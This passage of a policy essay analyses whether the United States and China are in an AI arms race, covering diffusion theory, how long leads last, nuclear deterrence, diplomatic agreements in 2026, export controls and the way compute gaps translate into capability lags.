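Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who devised the strategic-assets formula with Allan Dafoe, sets out the historical argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He disputes the leading-sector theory that a country rises by dominating a few new industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, which reviews the book, quotes political scientist Daniel Drezner's version of the theory, which attributes hegemony to a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

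Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more. He told The Wire China, a business magazine, that such a technology keeps improving and has uses in many industries. It also depends on complementary inventions and on changes in how people work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

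Ding's explanation of Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution emphasises the slow spread of iron machinery through many trades, whereas popular accounts credit cotton textiles. France had better scientific schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install, repair and adapt machines. Before the First World War, Germany led the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers.

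Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did lead in several of these industries, but American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained many more people to program them. Ding said on a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that diffusion was much more central than leading sectors in the historical data.

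In all of these cases the winner had what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training schemes and professional standards that produce many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones. This could outweigh a lead in invention. Suppose that a country's benefit from AI is the technology's capability multiplied by the share of the economy that uses it well. A country with a capability of 100 and a share of 10% gets 10 units, while a rival with a capability of 70 and a share of 30% gets 21. Ding believes that the United States is better than China at spreading technology, so his theory does not imply American decline.

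If he is right, coming second may even be a sensible plan. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, since those leaders expect China to put it to better use.

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, though, and hindsight makes it easier to say which technologies were general-purpose. They also unfolded over decades, whereas advocates of racing worry about a few years in which one country's military has something the other's lacks. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because mechanics and engineers take years to train, but AI may be able to do some of the engineering work needed to adopt it.

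### Human institutions and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that limited capability is only one of the things that hold a technology back. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want to reform such institutions, and they criticise people who cite a bottleneck as if it ended the discussion.

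They also criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck, a group they say includes many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. Narayanan and Kapoor published an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

The view of Kapoor and his colleagues implies that a short lead in AI would give a country little advantage, though they are not writing about rivalry between states. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If hospitals, factories and armies take years to absorb a new capability, a country that gets it six months early will have made little use of it before its rival catches up. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that an army with a brilliant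 AI design for a drone swarm would still need factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other.

The delay varies a lot by use, however. A new drug has to go through trials and a new drone has to be built in a factory, but a new hacking tool needs only a connection to its target. The bottleneck argument is therefore weaker for cyberattacks than for almost any other way a state might use AI.

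### No finish line

The space race had an obvious end, when Americans walked on the Moon. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no such end. A country that reaches a new capability first has an advantage only until its rival reaches it too. To win permanently, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and then monitor the rival, or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think that policymakers who mean one of these by "winning" should say so.

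They expect leads to be short because knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in what it calls distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers. Sometimes a competitor needs only to know that something works. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, but competitors such as DeepSeek could see from the release that models give better answers when they reason at length first. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

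Arbel and Tokson also don't expect lasting commercial dominance. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, which protects the biggest one from competitors. AI models have few such network effects, and customers switch between them for a lower price or a faster answer.

Arbel and Tokson name two technologies that have not leaked, stealth aircraft and EUV lithography. EUV is an awkward exception because frontier developers depend on chips made with it, and a leaked algorithm is of limited use to a company without the chips to exploit it. Leaks also depend partly on what a leader releases, since a rival can't distil a model that its developer keeps private. The rival might still steal the model. Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites a RAND finding that frontier companies are years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state hackers.

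### Could recursive self-improvement make a lead last?

The most important reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI could soon do AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI systems could improve the algorithms, then the chips, then the means of making chips, with each improvement speeding up the next. The paper quotes an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate.

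Arbel and Tokson accept that recursive self-improvement could produce a durable lead. But they expect diminishing returns and think shortages of hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would slow the leader until its competitors caught up. China is strong in electricity, although they exaggerate when they write that it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It added roughly a third of that amount.

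The toy equation for AI progress, d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^φ, helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that the leader starts with *A* = 1, that *c* is 0.2 a year, and that the follower is on the same curve six months behind. The leader's advantage in capability is then:

| φ | At the start | After 4 years | After 4.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
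| 2 | 10% | 50% | 500% |

With φ at 2, capability becomes infinite after five years, which is impossible, so only the direction of the change in the last row is meaningful. In every row, the follower reaches each capability level exactly six months after the leader. The rows differ in how far ahead the leader is during those six months.

The evidence on φ is mixed. Rendall and his co-authors think that the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of the process. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and what it does on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Such a result can go out of date within months, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. Even AI that could do only the checkable part of the work,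 such as making code run faster, might still speed up research considerably.

### Superintelligence and nuclear deterrence

Fearon doubts that even a lasting lead in superintelligence would let a country overpower a nuclear-armed rival. His argument starts from how nuclear weapons changed the balance of power.

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army to be able to destroy its cities, so a country's safety depended on the relative size of its forces and economy. That is no longer true. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares the old kind of war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by risking escalation.

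He also argues that there are limits to what a superintelligence could do. It could not break the laws of physics, or foresee which route a general will take if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It also could not reliably predict the outcome of something as complex as a first strike, because it would lack the necessary information however well it reasoned. Even if AI made missile defences perfect, a rival could smuggle small warheads into the defender's cities. Russia has already begun to develop a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

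Fearon concedes that AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital, and that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument, though he regards such control as fanciful.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* takes more seriously the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables enemy command systems. Fearon answers that an attacker who disabled those systems would probably gain only a temporary advantage. Rendall and his co-authors object that he seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses once were. This objection holds against some of his remarks but not against his main argument, which rests on limits that would constrain any intelligence.

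A bigger gap in Fearon's case is that great powers want more than survival. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington research group IAPS, counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party is ousted or if China stops being a great power. Nuclear weapons protect mainly against the first. North Korea's regime has survived, but the country is poor and has little influence, and Chinese leaders would hardly consider a similar position safe.

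### How talk of a race could create one

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) recounts a 2018 warning by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, that the story of an AI race was dangerous, as was any actual race. In a later chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and his co-authors quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that there is a race to AGI, but it is between American companies that use China as a justification. Both claims depend partly on what Beijing wants, which requires separate evidence.

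He calls the fiction dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling. American officials announce a race, Chinese officials conclude they are in one and speed up, and the Americans then point to the Chinese build-up. In Richardson's equations, this corresponds to raising *k* and *l*, which measure how strongly each state reacts to the other. Transformer reports a small example from the summer of 2025, when the White House published an AI plan that opened by describing a race for dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

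*Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes how believing in a race affects both governments. Officials put speed first, and sharing information about risks becomes politically sensitive. They also start to read the other side's precautions as offensive moves. Xiao adds that one country may mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack, a danger she considers peculiar to AI. Since she regards sweeping agreements as unrealistic, she proposes narrow steps such as technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.

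It is hard to show that rhetoric has this much influence, and one remark at a meeting is weak evidence. Americans have talked of an AI race with China since at least 2017. If China is still not racing for AGI, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argues, that suggests Chinese policy responds less to American rhetoric than he fears. He could reply that his warning is about the future and doesn't need to have come true yet. But rivals also react to each other's actions, and a government that stopped talking about a race while still restricting chips might not reassure anybody. Xiao herself accepts that the competition is real.

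### How large is the winner's advantage?

This dispute is mostly about how much a country gains by being first. Suppose that a new AI capability is worth 100 units a year for 20 years. The country that gets it first gains 2,000 units, and a rival that gets it six months later gains 1,950, only 2.5% less. Nobody would run serious risks for that difference. Advocates of racing reject the assumption that the leader's extra six months are worth no more than any other six months. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, traces Washington's strategy to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of that time to make AI safe.

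A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The monopoly lasted four years and did not bring permanent dominance. This is evidence against a lasting advantage from AI if progress stays gradual. Katzke and Futerman likewise accept that the leader would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if AI spread through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. The precedent is a much weaker guide if AI might improve itself during a lead of that length.

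As the model of Roussel and colleagues implies, the winner's advantage need not be zero for racing to stop making sense. Several developments over the next few years would help to show how large it is:

| What to watch | Sign of a large advantage | Sign of a small one |
|---|---|---|
| Time a follower needs to match a new capability | It lengthens | It stays at a few months or shrinks |
| Progress in laboratories that use AI for research | It keeps accelerating without a matching rise in chips and staff | It slows when chips or electricity run short |
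| Open-ended AI research by AI agents | Expert reviewers accept it, and it produces better models | Agents keep failing outside easily checked tasks |
| Market share | The first company to a capability keeps its customers | Customers move as soon as others match it |
| Productivity | It rises first and most in the country that leads in invention | It follows skills and adoption, wherever the inventors are |

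The first two need to be read together, because a follower that stayed six months behind would be much worse off if AI progress had become ten times faster.

Nobody can safely observe whether superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent, so the closest substitute is to observe how nuclear states arrange their forces. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A government that took a step like this would show that it feared a rival's lead in AI, and would also make that lead less useful.

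## Whether Washington and Beijing act like arms racers

Arms-race theory predicts that each government will spend more on AI when its rival does, and will hide its best systems so that the rival cannot copy them or prepare for them. It also predicts that each will refuse to sell the rival whatever they are competing over, and will reject agreed limits on AI because a rival that cheated would pull ahead.

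The predictions about spending and trade are better tests than those about talks and secrecy, because a government that really feared its rival would be very reluctant to fall behind or to supply the other side. An agreement to talk is weak evidence against a race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, but both kept building weapons for years afterwards. Secrecy is also weak evidence that a race is under way, because companies hide their methods from competitors even when they have no foreign enemy in mind.

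### Spending and trade

China has not matched American spending. Alibaba, one of its largest cloud companies, said in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in computing over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Ten companies spending at that rate would together spend a little over a quarter of the roughly $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies are putting into computing clusters in 2026. The one sharp rise in military spending, the Pentagon's request for autonomous weapons, has no visible Chinese counterpart, though China publishes no figure for military AI.

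A shortage of chips limits what Chinese companies can usefully spend, so the spending gap does not show that Beijing is unwilling to race. Its response to the chips on offer is better evidence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke in November 2026 of a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip Washington will license for sale there. Bessent said this was because China is trying to build up its own chip industry. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would take every chip it could get. Ordering few suggests that Beijing cares more about a secure supply than about the next year or two.

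Washington doesn't fit the prediction well either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country seriously racing would not have repeatedly loosened its chip controls, although the Commerce Department tightened them again three days before Trump and Xi met in November.

### What China wants from AI

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. People who think China wants to be first usually start with this plan, which also called for AI that would support military command and defence equipment. But its main numerical targets for 2030 were industry sizes of 1 trillion yuan for AI itself and 10 trillion for related businesses. Those targets show a desire to lead an industry, which is very different from wanting to build superintelligence before anyone else.

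Chinese companies provide more direct evidence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the goal was superintelligence. In his three-stage roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also named AGI as his company's aim. These are corporate ambitions, though, and Alibaba has a commercial interest in promoting a roadmap that requires enormous amounts of the cloud computing it sells. Companies in California benefit from similar talk.

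The state's own programme gives priority to adoption. In its "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025, the State Council told ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It set adoption targets for AI-equipped devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models well behind the frontier. Xi also emphasised adoption at a business summit in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026, praising innovations that had "empowered hundreds of trades and industries and reached millions of households" (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). China is also promoting its technology abroad. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

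Chinese developers' open-weight releases are odd conduct for an arms racer, because American laboratories can study the models at once. They make more sense for a company that is behind, which gives away few secrets by publishing, wins users, and takes revenue from leaders that charge for access. The releases are good evidence that Beijing tolerates open publication now, but they offer little evidence of what it would allow if a Chinese model took the lead.

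In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They limit part of this claim to what China says and does "in public", and most of the evidence they cite for it dates from 2025, including an NBC News report that people in China were beginning to discuss superintelligence. A secret programme might look much the same from outside. But it would need many chips, and only about a tenth of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China, where commercial developers already compete for it. Their judgement is probably right for now, but it would be worth revisiting if chips stopped being scarce.

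### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas.
- It would not need permission to let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which gives them the model's answers but not the model.
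- The controls would not cover technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases.
- Other open-source exports would go through a simplified form of licensing.

The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The list is still a draft, but companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version comes into force, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

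*US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, so the idea was not a quick response to anything Washington did that autumn. Li saw the talks then planned with Washington more as a change in the form of the rivalry than as a sign of easing tensions.

The draft brings Beijing closer to treating AI models as a strategic good, as an arms-race model predicts. It would be a weak embargo, though, because a foreign competitor could still question a restricted model through an app and train on the answers. The simplified licence is the provision most worth watching because it would let officials block the release of an open-weight model. If Beijing began to refuse licences for its best models, that would be much stronger evidence of racing than the list itself.

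### Washington's hold on its own developers

The US government also took more control of AI models in 2026. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

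An arms racer might well want such powers. Early access lets the armed forces and intelligence agencies examine a model before foreigners can, and export controls can keep it from a rival altogether. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials would not disclose how the arrangement works.

The withdrawal itself is harder to reconcile with a race. For 19 days Washington kept two of the country's best models off the market while Chinese developers carried on. A government that thought every week mattered would have been reluctant to do that. The episode fits better with a government worried about what China or criminals could do with the models.

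American AI development is also far less secret than the atomic bomb project was, as Rendall and colleagues note. The United States kept the Manhattan Project's existence secret. American AI laboratories withhold some of their strongest models, but they constantly announce new ones and sell access to them by subscription.

Trump's statements on AI changed a good deal during the autumn. In mid-September he called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. On 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). A month later he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that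 his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's position on the same day.

His wish to stay ahead of China hardly changed in these months, but he took the danger from AI itself more seriously at some times than at others. Much of the pressure on him about that danger came from Americans, including the heads and former employees of AI companies.

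### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, the eighth round of their trade consultations included an AI dialogue for the first time, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington and told Trump on 24 September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

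On the afternoon of 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). Beijing confirmed both the next day (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The two governments' accounts differ, more so for November than for September:

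| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| September: channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: military AI | Humans always involved in military decisions, and no autonomous AI in major military actions | No specific pledge |
| November: AI in general | The US lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models | The two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

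ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two September texts. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". For November, the American column uses Bessent's account from a television interview, and the Chinese column uses Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

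The September agreement is well documented but contains little detail. The American fact sheet does not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. On 12 November the two governments were still developing the channel and planned to share methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

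The Shenzhen commitments are weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but neither that phrase nor the military pledge is in Xinhua's summary. The summary does include a call for AI to stay under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version, but as Xi's own statement, not a joint commitment. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military pledge would work. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge was narrower, but both governments included it in their summaries.

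These agreements are so far promises rather than treaties, and none has published penalties or inspections. The measures that companies had to obey in 2026 were the American export controls and China's registration rule, both of which restrict the movement of technology. An arms-race model would predict roughly this pattern. China's readiness to discuss limits proves little, because China is behind and would give up less than the United States if the most advanced systems were limited.

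### Fear, trade or domestic politics

Trade explains much of the timing and setting of the talks. The September dialogue on AI was part of the trade consultations, unlike the Geneva talks of 2024, and Bessent worked on the incident channel while negotiating tariffs. Before the Shenzhen meeting, American officials said it would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. A tariff truce was due to expire in January 2027, so both governments had a reason to keep relations friendly. BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed to maintain the truce, but AsiaOne describes its future as unsettled.

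But a trade dispute would not produce a pledge about military decisions, or the September agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). And a government interested mainly in a trade deal would not have tightened its chip rules just before the meeting.

Domestic politics explains the changes in Trump's tone and much of what China builds, since AI Plus is above all a programme for economic growth. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying for a race with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in the outcome exaggerated a foreign threat. But domestic pressure did not create the dialogue. Asia Times notes that Reuters reported the plan for it on 21 July, almost two months before September's alarm over AI. Chinese commentators theorised that Washington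 had asked for talks because it feared it was losing.

A security dilemma best explains why the two governments restrict technology and seek reassurance at the same time. Bessent called the American lead a defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Two months earlier, China's minister of state security had cited the hacking abilities of American models as a danger to China. Each official treated his own country's AI as protection and the other's as a threat, which is the misperception that Jervis described. Shared language has not removed that misperception. In May 2026 both governments endorsed "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their statements and found that the two governments meant different things by the term.

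The dilemma is still mild. Fear of the other side affects what the two governments withhold from each other much more than how much they build, which depends mostly on customers and plans for growth. In Richardson's equations, *k* and *l* would be above zero but small compared with *g* and *h*. China's draft controls and the Pentagon's budget request are reasons to think that *k* and *l* may be rising, but neither measure has taken full effect yet.

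Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A shared definition of an AI incident would be a modest result, but it would give each government a specific basis for accusing the other of failing to report one.

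## How far compute determines who leads

On the scarcity view, the gap in AI capability should follow the gap in compute. The United States has added about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. A short calculation suggests that a sevenfold shortage of chips should not cause a longer lag than this, in which case the lag is not evidence against the scarcity view.

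### Turning a chip gap into a lag

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that learns to train an equally good model with half the compute has doubled its effective compute without adding any chips. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year and physical compute rises fourfold, effective compute rises 24-fold.

Suppose that a leader has *G* times as much effective compute as a follower, and that effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year in both countries. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *T* years, when *g*^*T* = *G*. In natural logarithms,

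*T* = ln(*G*) / ln(*g*)

The central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is that efficiency improves sixfold a year. If physical compute stood still, a sevenfold gap would then mean a lag of ln 7 / ln 6, or 1.09 years, which is 13 months. With physical compute also growing fourfold a year, the lag falls to 7 months. Other growth rates give quite different answers:

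| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in physical compute | Lag from a sevenfold gap | Lag from a twelvefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | none | 13 months | 17 months |
| 6 | 4 | 7 months | 9 months |
| 2.8 | 4 | 10 months | 12 months |
| none | 4 | 17 months | 22 months |
| 50 | 4 | 4 months | 6 months |

Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, even a huge shortage puts a country only a limited time behind. At 24-fold annual growth, a country with a hundredth of its rival's compute would be only 17 months behind. But the faster AI improves, the more capability each month of lag represents.

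The last two rows of the table are the extremes of the range that Ho and colleagues consider possible. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared Meta's Llama models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, and they attributed the rest of the frontier's improvement to better algorithms. The range is so wide mainly because they had only three such families to compare.

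Fourfold growth in physical compute a year looks reasonable, if slightly low. Ho and colleagues' figures imply about 4.5-fold growth. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports a Stanford University estimate equivalent to 5.3-fold growth.

Having one-seventh as much compute lowers capability by 0.33 points on Ho and colleagues' scale, slightly less than the difference between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, which came out about eight months apart.

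### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that both countries have the same algorithms and that capability depends only on effective compute. It also treats each country as a single developer.

An algorithm can improve efficiency more for whoever has more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a model design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Suppose that new methods multiply the leader's efficiency by 6 and the follower's by 4. A sevenfold gap in chips then becomes a 10.5-fold gap in effective compute. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the follower's lag rises from 7 months to 9.

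Some evidence suggests that scale matters in this way. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better model design improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose only about 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold. The small size of the models may explain the difference, but so may the fact that the study didn't test secret methods or the later stages of training.

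The compute gap between leading developers can also differ from the gap between national totals. If five American developers shared their country's compute equally and China gave half of its own to one company, each American developer would have 2.8 times as much compute as that company, which would lag by about four months. China could concentrate its chips this way but has not, and at least six firms compete for them.

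### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average is almost exactly the lag calculated for a sevenfold gap in compute, but the inputs to the calculation are so uncertain that it could easily have given five months or 12.

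The lag may have shortened in 2026. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones, with an average gap of 8 points on its capability index. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take seven months. A four-month lag and an 8-point gap can both be right if the frontier has recently risen faster than that. In that case, a four-month lag now represents as big a difference in ability as a seven-month lag did before.

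Some analysts give the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage, and their figures have fallen steeply. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%.

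Percentages like these are a poor guide because scores bunch together near the top of a test. The formula Ho and colleagues use implies that two models scoring 70% and 30% on a hard test could score 98% and 90% on an easier one. The comparison also depends heavily on which models and tests the analyst picks. The Chinese company Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for its Kimi K3 model in July. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, as scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

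These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic has disclosed test results for three of them, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is well ahead of Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too, but their real lag is probably somewhat longer than the lag between public models.

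The gap may also be about to grow. Ahmed (2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*) puts it at up to nine months. Even the Chinese state-run Global Times quotes a telecoms analyst, Xiang Ligang, who thinks the gap "could persist for quite some time" (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

### Better algorithms or more chips

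Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, ahead of chips. On the same day, his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 adds that many took far fewer.

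A training run of 10²⁶ operations is within reach of a large Chinese company. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, some 32,000 of them could finish the run in 90 days. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the same generation in early 2025, though Nvidia had weakened many of them to comply with export rules. If DeepSeek could not have trained a model like Claude, lack of know-how was at least as big an obstacle as lack of chips.

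OpenAI's figures also suggest that progress did not depend on chips alone. In November it published a measure of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although nearly three years separate them. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Both also use a lot of compute, however, so the similar pretraining scores don't mean that chips had stopped mattering.

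Ho and colleagues estimate a more even split. They attribute about 0.3 points, or a little over half, of the frontier's annual 0.55-point rise to better algorithms.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is one company's account of one model, and it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of the investment.

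Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His two claims are compatible if, as Anthropic argues, finding better algorithms depends on compute.

### What DeepSeek's results showed about cost

The low cost that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025 covered only one training run. In its technical report on the V3 model, the company counted 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which comes to about $5.6 million. The company said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the whole cost of developing the model. The run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had, for just under two months. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1, its reasoning model, at $294,000.

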